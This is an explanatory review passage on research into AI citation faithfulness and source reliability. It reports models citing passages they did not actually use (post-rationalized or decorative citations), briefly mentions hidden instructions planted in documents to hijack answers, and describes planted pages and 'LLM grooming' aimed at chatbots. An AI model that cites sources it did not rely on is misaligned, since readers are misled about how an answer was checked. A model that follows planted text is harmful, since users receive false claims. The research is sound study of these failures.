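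In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to answer using only the five passages it was given, with exactly one citation per sentence. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor that mentions the role. The researchers then added four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

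They also added a control that the original test lacked. A model might cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they subtracted the rate at which it did so without them:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

If the first answer didn't cite the planted passage, the second term is zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model then repeats its original answer because it always chose the most likely next word.

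The control matters more when the answer already cites the passage elsewhere. The researchers picked these passages because the answer cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the rate was 79 to 90%, counting any citation of the passage. These high rates alone therefore do not show post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan based their main results on passages that the first answer hadn't cited:

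| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

*Share of cited sentences whose citation moved to the passage with the planted words, from Khan and Bhuyan.*

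For the original Qwen model, the citation moved for about one sentence in eight across the three Wikipedia datasets. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which uses web pages. RAGTruth's answers are also longer, and four datasets are too few to show whether answer length or page type explains the lower rate.

On Natural Questions, which both studies used, the rate for uncited passages was 14% for Qwen and 57% for Command R+. The missing control probably doesn't explain the gap, because the control's value for those passages should be about zero. The two studies used different models, chose the planted words differently, and counted different cases. The results for random documents were close, at 10.8% and 12%.

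The other three columns of the table show results for search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. Their training rewarded correct final answers and, unlike the citation rewards described earlier, ignored whether each citation was right. This training left the rates roughly unchanged. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, and the results are inconsistent with a larger improvement on any dataset. The only statistically clear change was that R-Search's rate on RAGTruth got worse, rising by three points.

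These agents had learned to run their own searches, but in this test they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. Khan and Bhuyan therefore don't rule out that the training improves citations when an agent can search for itself.

Planting shows how a model places a citation, but not where the answer came from. In the Joker example, the model may well have read Ledger's name in passage 1 and then attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading, that a model told to answer from the passages is just following that instruction when it cites one that now contains the words. They didn't check by hand how often this applies. This reading doesn't justify the Joker citation, because the cartoon summary still had nothing about the film.

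The test also misses decorative citations, which it seems designed to catch. A model could always write "Berlin" from training and cite the page that names Germany's capital, ignoring any planted words. Its citations would pass, so a low rate on this test isn't evidence that a model used its sources.

### Removing the evidence

A more direct approach is to delete a source and measure how much the answer depended on it. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write, so researchers can calculate how likely the same statement would have been without the source:

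effect of a source = log p(statement, all sources) − log p(statement, all sources but this one)

A large effect means the statement becomes much less likely when the source is gone.

Testing every sentence of a long document separately takes a lot of computation. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a shortcut:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of the sentences and calculate the probability of the original statement from what remains.
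3. Repeat this with other random selections, 32 times or more.
4. Fit a simple model that gives each sentence a weight, according to how much its presence raised the probability.

The fitting favours explanations that rely on only a few sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, two of the documents' 98 sentences accounted for most of the effect.

Removing text from the documents can reveal sources that a search for support would miss. If a model misreads a sentence, nothing in the documents supports its claim, but deleting that sentence still makes the model less likely to produce the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, and *ContextCite* ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

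If deleting a cited page has little effect on the model's answer, it is hard to tell whether the model used that page. Suppose two pages both give 1934 as the year the Tarrow Bridge opened. If someone deletes one, the model can still take the year from the other, so neither page seems to matter much. The same happens if the model could have written the year from its training.

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, reduced the second problem by leaving out questions that the model answered correctly without any sources. Their agents searched a network of linked facts, typically visiting ten to twelve entries and citing about two. The cited entries mattered to one agent's accuracy on the remaining 25 questions, which fell from 76% to 36% when the researchers deleted them. When they deleted the same number of random entries instead, its accuracy was 84%.

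The agent also relied on entries it did not cite. Its accuracy fell to 68%, a drop of two answers out of 25, when the researchers deleted only the entries it had visited but not cited. It fell by the same amount when they kept only the cited entries. Two other versions of the agent depended far more on uncited material. When only the cited entries remained, their accuracy fell from 80% to 28% and from 72% to 24%.

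*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a single answer, which cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark listed as evidence. *ProvenAI* removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. One of the cited documents had little influence, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. Some of those changes may have been trivial, because even irrelevant text can alter a model's output.

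### Replacing the evidence

Deleting a source leaves the model free to fall back on something else. Replacing it with a conflicting one forces a choice.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth used this approach in an October 2026 audit of legal reasoning, *Cited but Not Consulted*. Seven open models read the facts of a case, gave a verdict and named the legal authority behind it. The researchers then kept the facts and changed the authority. In one test, they replaced Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private and family life, with Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment.

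When told to name the authority, the models named the right one in 67 to 100% of answers, depending on the model and dataset. Changing the authority changed their verdict less often, in 30 to 77% of the court cases and 43 to 50% of the contract questions. But the facts of a case can show a violation of both articles or neither, so a model can correctly give the same verdict twice. In the 12 instances among the contract questions where the verdict should have changed, the models changed it only 50 to 67% of the time.

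In another test, the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and at most 22% of answers changed. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the text describing the case was still there and a lawyer might have given the same answer. The authority in these tests was usually part of the question or the case text, so the results apply only loosely to citations of web pages.

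Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested directly whether a model had used the passages it retrieved. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if the new answer had the false number, and that it had relied on its training if the answer had the original number.

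By this measure, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from training. Among five sizes of Qwen model, the smallest had the lowest rate and the largest had the highest, at 13.3%. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of intermediate size from another company, had a higher rate than any of them. When the four larger models relied on training, they still cited a passage for 89 to 100% of the claims, about as often as when they used the passages.

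The rates depend on how far the replacement is from the truth. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers shifted a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they shifted it by 120 to 200 years. A model is arguably right not to place a modern event in the wrong century, so the smaller changes give a better estimate.

An early version of the test exaggerated the problem. The researchers had changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage with "2029" in its text could still have the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that repeated "2016" may have read it in the title. After they corrected this, the rate for the same Qwen model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

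The largest Qwen model flagged the false dates as possible errors in about a quarter of cases. For example, when asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, with two citations, but added that the passages might contain an error.

Models didn't always rely on answers they had learned in training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the false passages for 191 of those 220. This is evidence against the idea that models usually write familiar facts from training and cite sources they didn't use.

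Still, changing the passage creates a conflict with the training data, and the two normally agree. The test shows which one the model follows in a conflict, but both may contribute to an ordinary answer, so a sentence in it may not have a single source.

Abbas and colleagues used their results to test the removal method. On the same Qwen model's claims, *ContextCite* scored 0.507 for distinguishing those that came from training from those that came from the passages, while guessing would score 0.5. *ContextCite* measures how much a source raises the probability of a statement, and a source can raise that probability even if the model would have written the statement anyway.

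Entailment classifiers, which check whether a passage supports a claim, were no better than guessing either. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, arguing that a model writes a claim from its training and then picks a passage that agrees with the claim. That can't explain their own result, because they had removed the original number from every passage. A careful reader would have rejected all these citations, so the result mainly shows that the classifiers are poor at detecting a wrong number. Outside the experiment, the page and the model's training usually agree, so even a perfect support check couldn't show which of them the sentence came from.

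### Looking inside the model

The planting and replacement tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Van Dort and Heuss instead examined the calculations inside Llama-3.1-8B as it either added or omitted a citation.

The researchers used a technique called activation patching. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them through a series of layers. The researchers ran the same question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a similar sentence that didn't answer the question. They then copied some activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to add a citation.

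After the answer, the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference for the bracket over the full stop, and scored each patch by how much of the difference between the two runs it restored:

score = (preference after patching − preference with irrelevant document) / (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

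A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for a citation.

Much of the effect came from matching names. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the early layers seemed to mark the one in the question as a name the document also mentioned. The question had the same words in both runs, yet copying the activations at that one word between runs could restore or remove the citation. Later layers passed the signal on and combined it with others. Disrupting one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no single component could reliably produce a citation on its own.

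The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss therefore suggest that a separate process determines whether the model cites, running alongside the writing of the answer but not depending on it. If so, a model could take the answer from training and cite the document because the document mentions the right country.

To check that they had found the right components, the researchers made them stronger or weaker:

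- Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.
- Weakening a related set by 40% removed nine of 13 unwanted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.
- On harder questions that needed several documents, strengthening them raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

The first two results are good evidence that these components influence citing. They don't establish that the citations are unfaithful, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers and so couldn't tell whether answering uses the same components.

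The experiment also made name matching an easy and sensible way to judge relevance, because the relevant document mentioned the subject of the question and the irrelevant one was a sentence about something else. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. A model that only matched names would cite it, while one that used the content would not.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models answering short factual questions. Researchers use these models partly because several of the tests need probabilities and internal activations, which companies don't normally give outsiders. The replacement test also needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of answers in the main dataset had one, but only 16.5% did in a set of long explanations. We therefore don't know how often a commercial research agent post-rationalizes when it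 writes a long report.

Support scores can't show whether a model used the passages it cites. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test with 47 scientific questions, GPT-5.5 gave highly relevant answers but scored only 0.417 for how well the cited passages supported its claims. The paper interprets the low score as a sign that the model relied little on those passages. It may have, but it could also have used the passages and cited the wrong ones for its claims, as many systems do.

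### The case for caring only about support

If a reader can confirm the Tarrow Bridge's opening year on a reliable cited page, it may not matter whether the model used that page to write the sentence. A historian may also write a familiar date from memory and then find a book to cite for it, and nobody objects as long as the historian has checked the book.

Two answers reported by Abbas and colleagues show that whether an answer is faithful to its sources is a separate question from whether it is true. After the researchers changed the year in the passages, a model wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on 29 June 1967, which was faithful to the passages but absurd. In another case, the passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, but the model gave the correct year, 1037, and cited them anyway, so the citation was unfaithful. A reader who checked the passages would have found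 the conflict in the second case, but in the first the passages would have confirmed the error.

A page that agrees with the model's claim may be stronger evidence if the model didn't copy from it. A copied sentence is supported only by the page it came from, but if the model learned the year elsewhere and the page independently gives the same year, two sources agree. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they say such a page cannot confirm the claim.

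How much the agreement is worth depends on how the system found the page. Suppose each page has a 5% chance of repeating a particular wrong date. If the system checks the date against one page, it will find false agreement 5% of the time. If it can choose from ten independent pages, the chance that at least one agrees is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

These numbers are only illustrative, because real pages often copy one another. But a system that writes a claim first and then looks for a page that supports it is more likely to find one as it searches more pages, and the reader sees only the supporting page. The argument for caring only about whether the source supports the claim therefore works best for readers who can judge the page and who also look for conflicting evidence when the answer matters.

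### The case for caring where the sentence came from

Many readers, like the patient in the earlier drug interaction example, can't judge the cited page. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples of fields where the documents are complex and checking an answer against them takes expertise. If the system wrote the answer from what it learned in training, the citation misleads these readers about how the answer was checked.

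This difference matters in practice when sources change. Suppose a hospital lowers the recommended dose in its guideline from 20 mg to 10 mg. A system that uses the guideline will change its answer, but one that relies on training may continue to recommend 20 mg while citing the new document. Before the change, the two systems could have given identical answers with identical citations. The small replacements that Abbas and colleagues made resemble this situation, and one model ignored them in 4.6% of cases and another in 8.5%. A support check would catch such an error after it happened, if someone ran the check and it detected the wrong number. Someone who knew that the system didn't use the guideline could have anticipated the error.

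Knowing where a sentence came from can also help developers correct errors. Worledge and colleagues point out that checking a wrong answer against other sources does little to explain why the model gave it. If removal identifies a misread sentence or a hidden instruction, the developer knows what to fix. They also argue that legal work needs both sources that confirm that a document follows local law and the training documents from which the model borrowed its concepts.

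Crediting authors is harder. A decorative citation credits a page that contributed nothing, while pages that shaped the answer may go uncited, and search results can support claims without being cited. Faithful inline citations would solve only part of the problem. Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation in a way that requires it to point to a document the system retrieved for the answer. If a model learned a fact in training from a local historian's website, there may be no retrieved document to credit. Influence on the answer is also a poor measure of the credit an author deserves, since removing even an irrelevant page can change the answer.

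Knowing which sentences influenced an answer might also help predict errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to judge whether its own answers were correct, giving it either all the documents or only the sentences that had most influenced the answer. With only those sentences, it was considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the benefit may have come from having less text to read, since the same selection also improved the model's answers, apparently by removing distractions. A stronger test would compare the influential sentences with an equally short selection of relevant ones.

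There is little evidence that, among sentences the cited page supports, those written from training are false more often than those written from the page. In the replacement experiments, relying on training produced the correct answer because the researchers had made the passages wrong. The health audit found no relation between support and medical quality, but it didn't measure whether Google's model had used the pages. Testing whether origin affects accuracy would require many supported sentences, each labelled by origin and by whether it is true.

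Readers can't yet get reliable information about whether a claim came from the cited source or from the model's training. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's confidence in a number with and without the source passages. It did better than guessing, but it mostly recognised facts that the model could have supplied from training, whether or not it had done so. When the researchers used the detector to flag claims as coming from training, fewer than half of the flags were right for every one of the six models.

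## Whether the source is reliable and the sentence true

A lorry driver asks a chatbot for the weight limit on the Tarrow Bridge. The chatbot's search returns three haulage directories that give a limit of 18 tonnes and a council notice from last month that lowers the limit to 7.5 tonnes after an inspection. The chatbot answers, "The limit is 18 tonnes [1][2][3]," and cites the three directories.

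All three links open, and each page supports the whole sentence, so citation recall and citation precision are both perfect. The citations may also be faithful, if the model took the figure from the directories. The answer is still wrong, and a driver who clicked every link would find no sign of the error.

A chatbot might cite three directories that were correct until last month but are now out of date, and leave out the only page with different information. If the directories all copied the same old council notice, the three citations provide no more evidence than one would. Other pages are wrong from the day they are published, because the author made a mistake, nobody checked what a language model wrote, or someone planted a false story.

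### Which sources AI systems cite

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested assistants on subjects where bad sources are common. They asked about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They phrased the question about each claim in six ways, three as someone checking it and three as someone who believed it. They then looked up the websites the assistants cited in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates the reliability of news outlets and other sites.

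| | Perplexity | Qwen Chat | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per answer | 6 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Credible sources | 86.3% | 80.0% | 75.2% | 71.4% |
| Low-credibility sources | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Answers citing disinformation sites | 3.5% | 4% | 14% | 15% |

*Sources cited for 100 debunked claims in late 2025, from Vykopal and colleagues. The two credibility rows leave out websites without a rating.*

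Only about 2% of the rated sources from the two ChatGPT models had low credibility, but the models cited so many sources that about one answer in seven included a disinformation site. The test was also fairly easy, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim. Almost nine in ten ChatGPT answers cited a fact-checking site, which wouldn't be possible for a new rumour that fact-checkers hadn't covered yet.

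Vykopal and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the answers. For GPT-5's answers on local issues, the cited pages supported 82.7% of claims, but those from credible sites alone supported only 63.9%. Many of the other pages came from unrated sites, which may still be reliable. Small gaps between these two measures mean little, since for Qwen's health answers the credible pages scored higher than all the cited pages, which include them.

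A cited page can also be written by a language model. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected 26,266 pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in answers to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract the text of 19,154 of them, which they ran through Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-generated text. Pangram classed about 16% of these pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

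The true share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 texts, half written by people and half by AI models. But when the researchers tried it on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as AI-written, it missed about 31%. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the share would be around 23%. People may have written some of those 105 articles, though, in which case Pangram's actual miss rate was lower.

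Copilot had the highest share of AI-generated pages among its sources, at 27.8%, and ChatGPT had the lowest, at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is a share of everything it cited, including pages the researchers couldn't read, so it is too low to compare directly with the 16%.

An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong, and Pangram can't detect whether anyone checked it. The concern is that one model will use another's unchecked answer as evidence. Factually, one of the sites with the most flagged pages, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and warns on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." A reader who follows a chatbot's citation to one of its articles may not see that warning. Allaham and Diakopoulos searched 200 flagged pages for a statement about the use of AI and found none.

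AI systems mostly cite established organisations on mental health. For *Sources of Truth* (2026), Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues put 20 routine questions in English to the free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity and to Google's AI Overviews in June and July 2026. Government sites and commercial health sites each received 22.6% of the citations, and academic sources received 21.6%. Ten websites received 43.6%, so an error on one of them could reach many people.

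The mix of cited sources varied with the type of question. Academic sources made up 56.9% of citations for questions about whether a treatment works. For questions about medication, where companies have the most to gain, commercial sites made up 33.7%, their largest share for any type of question. Adding "List your Sources." to a question barely changed the mix.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked three of the questions in six other languages. Answers in English had 12.3 citations on average, compared with 9.2 in the other languages. ChatGPT gave no citations in 33% of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 23% of its answers in Japanese. Only 37.6% of the citations for Twi questions and 46.2% of those for Spanish questions led to a page that seemed to suit the reader's language.

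The researchers sorted websites by type of organisation, not by accuracy. A government page can be out of date, and a commercial page about side effects can be correct. The results are therefore better evidence of which types of organisation provide information to patients than of how often that information is wrong.

### What gets a page cited

Many companies now sell advice on how to get AI systems to cite a website. They often recommend adding a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box or details about the author. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) tested this advice on 158,099 answers to commercial questions, mostly about home internet in the United States. The answers came from small models that the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity offer to developers.

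Across all websites, pages with a list of frequently asked questions received 18.1% more citations than pages without one. But popular websites, which get more citations anyway, are more likely to have such lists. When the researchers compared pages from the same website, the advantage disappeared, as it did for the other recommended features. Only pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked had a reliable advantage.

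To see more of the process, Chen and Koudas sent the same questions through the companies' developer services, where they could see ChatGPT's searches and the pages returned. ChatGPT rewrote each question as about four search queries, retrieved 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own ranking and only 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. Every page it cited came from its search results.

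How often ChatGPT's search retrieved a page and how highly it ranked the page explained 32% of the differences in citations between pages of the same website. All the measured features of the pages together explained 2.8%. This shows that the choice happens in the search, but most of what determines the search's ranking remains unknown. The search doesn't simply follow Google's ranking, because 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

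After the search, the order of the retrieved sources can also affect which ones a model cites. In a separate experiment, ChatGPT's model received the same eight sources in different orders. It cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

None of this involves checking whether a page is true, and a page can match a question perfectly and still be false. Chen and Koudas didn't measure accuracy, so they can't say whether the engines favour accurate pages for some other reason. Among pages with the same rank, ChatGPT was also more likely to cite a company's own website, which may be the best source for a product's price but the worst for its quality.

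Publishers also influence which sources an AI cites, because they decide which software may read their sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos point to earlier research in which reputable news sites blocked AI companies' software more often than sites that spread misinformation did. If AI companies respect those blocks, the better source may never reach the model.

### Planted pages

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, showed how little it can take to plant a false claim. He published an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", invented a contest in South Dakota, and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating this to people who asked about it, he said in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

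Germain's article had a title that matched the question, and nobody else had written about the subject. A Business Insider reporter tried to take his place with an article of her own, but failed. Germain thinks she failed partly because his BBC report and some blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC report said it was false.

Germain also found companies using the method to promote medical products and financial services. People buying clothes face a similar problem. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that a company called Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. The answers included risky websites, such as fake versions of real shops, 15% of the time for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Only 9% of the answers with risky websites warned the shopper away.

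Political planting happens on a much larger scale. The Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filtered the network out of its training data. The network's apparent aim was to reach AI models more than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

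*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that figure. It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. In their own test in April 2025, the researchers collected 416 answers from four chatbots to questions about Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

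Almost all the answers that cited Pravda responded to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search finds mainly poor sources. Data voids also explain the hot-dog title, but they don't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles is well placed to fill such gaps, and the researchers accept that people sometimes create the gaps on purpose.

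The answers didn't always make clear what kind of site they were citing. Of the 34 that cited Pravda sites, four used them to support a false claim. About a third of the others presented the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports", which made an invented story look like one side of a real dispute.

The wording of a question can also lead a chatbot to cite poor sources. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted questions, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Some of these citations may have been reasonable, since an answer about Russia's position can properly cite its government. But people who already believe a false story are the most likely to demand evidence for it,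 and they would get more citations that seem to confirm it.

### Several citations, one origin

Several sources are better than one only if they are independent. Suppose each of the three haulage directories has a 10% chance of giving the wrong weight limit. If their editors each checked the limit separately, the chance that all three are wrong is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three sources copied the same notice, the chance is still 10%. The answer shows three numbers in brackets after the sentence whether or not they did.

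Copying can also hide where a story came from. Maristany de las Casas found that when ChatGPT was asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. ChatGPT listed the repost alongside verified sources. A reader wary of RT would not have seen its name in the link.

Even a scientific journal can repeat a made-up claim. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by computer screens. ChatGPT then suggested it to people who described sore, itchy eyes, Smithsonian Magazine reported. Three researchers in India cited the team's fake papers as real in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their article, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, published on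 Nurse.org. Until the retraction, a chatbot could have cited both the fake papers and the peer-reviewed article, and a reader would have had little reason to suspect that both relied on the same invention.

### Frequent citations and accurate answers

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the systems that cite most often also answer most accurately. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages. They gave all 2,100 questions to six models with web search and told the models to cite their sources.

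| Model | Answers with a citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

*Citation and accuracy on questions about the day's news, from Suzgun and colleagues.*

GPT-5 almost always cited a source but gave a wrong answer about one time in seven. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and was considerably more accurate than GPT-5. Across the six models, the correlation between the rankings for citation frequency and accuracy was weak (0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Six models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and the comparison doesn't show whether answers with citations are more accurate than answers without them from the same model.

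The multiple-choice format also inflated the accuracy figures somewhat. When the researchers repeated the test on one day's questions without the answer options, the average score fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

About a third of the errors came from answers that relied on the wrong page. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language pages gave 10 to 12%. A model that repeated the figure from an English page got the question wrong, even though its citation could have fully supported the answer. In this test, "wrong" means different from the BBC article, and the English figure might be just as good for another year or a different definition of a sailor. An ordinary reader would see only one of the two figures and wouldn't know that the sources differed.

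This happened often with Hindi questions. The models cited English Wikipedia for them more often than any Hindi news outlet, and accuracy was 79%, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. Only 3.3% of errors came from misunderstanding the right article, while more than 70% came from finding the wrong page or nothing useful.

### When naming the source helps

The driver got a false sentence with three perfect citations, but a true sentence can also have a useless citation. For example, the chatbot could have correctly written "The limit is 7.5 tonnes" and cited a page about the bridge's paintwork. A driver who checked the sources would accept the false sentence and might reject the true one.

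Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. Many of the correct AI Overviews in Oumi's test lacked full support from their sources, while a web page fully supported Germain's hot-dog title, which was false.

Defenders of citations can reply that readers can at least recognise, look up or distrust a named source, whereas an AI answer without one gives them nothing to judge. Germain makes a similar point about ordinary search results. Someone who visits his website and reads that he is the world's best hot-dog eater will probably suspect that he is biased. Someone who reads the same sentence from a chatbot, with no link, doesn't have that clue.

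The reply works best when the problem is visible in the source's name or on the page, as when a company ranks its own product first. It also requires the reader to look, and to know something about the source or be able to find out. The reply works badly for a reposted RT article, an unlabeled AI-generated page, or a fake paper that looks real, because the information that would make a reader suspicious is missing.

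Even when the answer leaves out a better page, an informed reader can use the named sources to work out where to look next. A driver who knows that councils set weight limits might notice that all three citations lead to directories, and check the council's website before crossing the bridge.

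## How citations change readers' trust

Suppose a lorry driver asks a chatbot for a bridge's weight limit and gets an answer with three citations. The driver might say the answer looks trustworthy, prefer it to another chatbot's answer without citations, or act on it by driving onto the bridge. Researchers have measured all three kinds of response, and citations affect them differently.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools for judging AI answers, defines trust as a belief or attitude towards a system, and reliance as the behaviour of accepting or rejecting what the system produces. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. They measure reliance by checking whether people give the system's answer as their own. Preference differs from both, because someone who votes for the better of two answers may trust neither.

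More trust is not always an improvement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI output and underreliance as rejecting correct output. A citation is a good cue if it raises trust in right answers more than in wrong ones:

benefit of a cue = change in acceptance of right answers − change in acceptance of wrong answers

Suppose citations raise readers' acceptance of right answers from 70% to 80%, and of wrong answers from 50% to 60%. Readers have become more trusting but no better at telling the two apart, so the benefit is zero. If acceptance of wrong answers had stayed at 50%, the benefit would be ten percentage points. To measure this, researchers have to know which answers are right and compare acceptance of both kinds, which several of the best-known studies of citations didn't do.

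### Ratings of trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people from an online research panel ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The citations came from a Google search for pages that matched the finished answer, but some people got random links found for other people's questions.

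Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain of about 0.4 points is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one citation and five could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues also conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their analysis gives this little support. Citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. They didn't test whether that gain differs from zero.

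The loss of 0.27 is hard to explain. A citation appeared on the screen as a number in brackets, and people saw its address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for fewer than one answer in ten. For the other answers, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. The checked answers would need ratings almost three points lower to reduce the average by 0.27, but those with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations.

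The gap may instead reflect differences between the people in the two groups. Each person rated up to ten answers under the same conditions, but the analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent. This makes chance differences between people look more like real effects, so the main result is also less certain than it seems.

A larger experiment found a smaller effect in the same direction. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, registered their plan in advance and recruited 4,927 US adults. Each person read nine answers by Google's AI on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw the answers without links, and another saw the same text with working links. People rated on a seven-point scale how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings after reversing the one for bias.

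Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. To check these results, Li and Aral repeatedly shuffled people between the groups at random. A gap in trust that large appeared in about 3% of the shuffles, so the effect on trust is probably real, though very small.

For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral also made a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these versions, a difference that could be due to chance. People showed no sign of noticing the bad links even in the first answer they read, on which they spent the most time. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or invented, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that one bad link does little to lower trust in an answer. They didn't test an answer in which every link was bad.

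Two of the Google answers in Li and Aral's study contained mistakes, though the study wasn't designed to compare right and wrong answers. The one about how governments fight inflation included policies for fighting deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who looked at the article would have had a strong hint that something was wrong. Yet links clearly raised trust in this answer, and in only two of the other eight. This result suggests that links are a poor cue for whether to trust an answer, but one answer can't settle the question.

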